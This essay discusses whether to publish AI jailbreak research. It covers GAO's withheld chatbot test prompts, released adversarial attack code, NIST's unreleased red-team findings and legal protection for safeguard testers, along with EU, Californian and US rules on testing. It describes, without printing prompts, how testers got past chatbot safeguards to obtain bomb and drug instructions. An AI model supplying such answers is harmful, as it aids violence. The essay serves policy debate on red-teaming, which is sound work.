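Kevin Walsh, who directed GAO's work on the chatbot tests, told Cybernews that there had been "rigorous internal debate" about whether to release the results, but that staying silent would have been like "putting your head in the sand". GAO published its findings, the companies' replies and a description of its method, but withheld the prompts and the most sensitive answers.

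Publication probably gave criminals little help, because they could already have learned from earlier studies that chatbots sometimes fail. Publishing a set of prompts that had worked on four popular products would have saved them hours of trial and error. Legislators and customers did learn that the safeguards on all four products could fail.

Withholding the prompts prevents outsiders from repeating the tests or judging how much the investigators contributed to the plans. Anthropic, for example, could not verify the findings. GAO could give each company the conversations with its own chatbot without publishing them. OpenAI evidently had the ChatGPT conversations, since it repeated the requests on a newer model. An independent reviewer with access to all four sets of conversations could also settle the dispute over what the chatbots supplied and what the investigators added.

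Some academics publish far more. Zou, Wang and colleagues, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), released the code for an automated attack after notifying the affected companies. They argued that the method was simple and that any determined team would have found it. Published attacks let other researchers catch mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues could show how much success rates depend on the judge because they could run the attacks themselves. Smaller developers, who can't afford to build an attacker model, can also use published attacks to test their own products.

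The case for publishing code depends on how quickly defenders can use it. Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often give the company about 90 days to fix it before they publish the details. This works less well for jailbreaks, because a developer may block one prompt without stopping others like it, and the same attack may work on competitors' chatbots. A tester would therefore have to warn several companies, and none could promise a complete fix.

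Deciding whether to publish a jailbreak is harder for open-weight models, because it will keep working on copies people have already downloaded. But publishing it adds less danger than this suggests, since those people can also remove the model's refusals. Attack code is most dangerous when it works on a highly capable closed model whose developer has not yet found a defence.

Testers may also keep questions secret so that developers can't train models on them, as Scale and CAISSI did with DualChem. When secret material is too risky to publish, letting approved researchers inspect it, as MLCommons does, is a good compromise.

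Keeping the results secret as well is much harder to justify. In October 2024, about 40 researchers attacked several AI systems over two days in an exercise that NIST ran with the company Humane Intelligence. They found 139 new ways to get past safeguards, but NIST never released the report. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. NIST declined to comment. Some of the systems' developers had representatives at the exercise and could have acted on what they saw, but other developers could not learn from the results. NIST could have published the number and types of failures without the prompts.

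### Protecting honest testers

A person testing a chatbot's safeguards sends much the same messages as a criminal trying to defeat them. A company that monitors for misuse may therefore close the tester's account, as happened to one of GAO's investigators and to the researchers who tested MasterKey on Baidu's chatbot. A government agency can open another account and has lawyers, but a student may have to abandon the research and may also fear a lawsuit for breaking the terms of service.

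*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow rules on reporting what they find. It also proposes that companies promise not to suspend these researchers' accounts, because a company could otherwise still stop the research by cutting off access.

A criminal could claim to be a researcher. The proposal partly addresses this by having someone other than the company, such as a university, review applications for protected access. A company could also restore a suspended account on appeal if its owner had reported the weakness promptly and kept the harmful answers private. Advance approval would be more useful for long projects, while appeals would also protect people who found a weakness by accident. Under either system, the company could still withhold dangerous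 answers.

A voluntary EU code of practice from 2025 gives some testers some protection. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree not to retaliate, in court or by technical means, against the independent evaluators they give access to, as long as the evaluators respect certain limits. The code doesn't protect people who test without applying for access.

American law gives chatbot testers only limited protection. Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy against prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. The policy covers research into security flaws, and a chatbot that explains how to make a drug may not count as having one. It also doesn't prevent private lawsuits. It is unclear whether jailbreaking breaks the hacking law at all. In 2021, the Supreme Court held that a person who has permission to use information on a computer does not break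 that law by using it for an improper purpose. A paying customer could rely on that decision, but a prosecutor might argue that the customer never had permission to obtain the forbidden answers.

### Whom the law binds

The EU's AI Act contains the clearest duty to test. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to evaluate them, carry out and document adversarial testing, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The duty also covers open-weight models, and American companies that offer their models in the EU. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

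These duties concern "systemic" risks, meaning harm on a large scale. In the code of practice, these risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A developer could therefore satisfy the code without testing whether its chatbot explains how to make methamphetamine or launder money.

California's law on frontier developers, which took effect in January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, summarise their assessments of new models and say how far outside evaluators took part, though they don't have to use any. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, through certain kinds of event. Expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon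 is one of these, but help with an ordinary explosive is not. The definition also excludes information publicly available elsewhere in a similar form. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Under US federal law, it is a crime to teach someone to make or use an explosive, or to distribute information about how to do so, with the intention that someone will use it for a federal crime of violence. It is also a crime to give the information to a particular person while knowing that they intend to use it that way. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

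This offence does not obviously cover asking a chatbot for bomb instructions, because the person asking is learning rather than teaching. It would cover passing the answer to an accomplice for an attack. Other laws punish people who build bombs illegally, make illegal drugs or launder money, whether or not a chatbot helped. A developer that trained its chatbot to refuse will rarely have the intention or knowledge that this offence requires.

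The law is least clear about people who make attack tools. A jailbreak generator produces prompts, not bomb instructions, and no federal statute clearly forbids making or publishing such a generator for testing. Selling it to someone the seller knew was planning a crime could amount to helping with that crime. A researcher who publishes a general-purpose tool doesn't have that knowledge, even if a criminal later uses it. The European and Californian testing and disclosure duties apply to developers of very large models, so they would not cover someone who only prompts an existing model to attack another.

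### What lawmakers are planning

CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) reports that Hassan, who will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee after the new Congress takes over in January, will devote one of her first hearings to AI risks. FedScoop reports that she will look into requiring more rigorous safety testing. GAO made no recommendations because it was examining private products, not a government programme. Senator Maria Cantwell has told the Senate Commerce Committee that the federal government, including its national laboratories, must lead the testing of the most advanced models.

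A new law could fill a large gap, because the White House's testing framework is voluntary. The framework concerns models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), so it offers little assurance about bombs or drugs. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House completed the framework in August but had not published it by September.

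CAISSI and two other federal agencies published ten voluntary practices in October for companies that train and test advanced AI agents. The agencies recommend independent auditors and prompt sharing of information about incidents. But according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, an incident means an agent taking significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary told it to take. Jailbreaking a chatbot to get bomb instructions would not fit that definition.

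The British government plans to amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover the reporting and review of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement that would let independent experts check how developers manage risks. The AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham has asked companies to cooperate and offered them the institute's help with testing, but the institute still can't force them to accept it.
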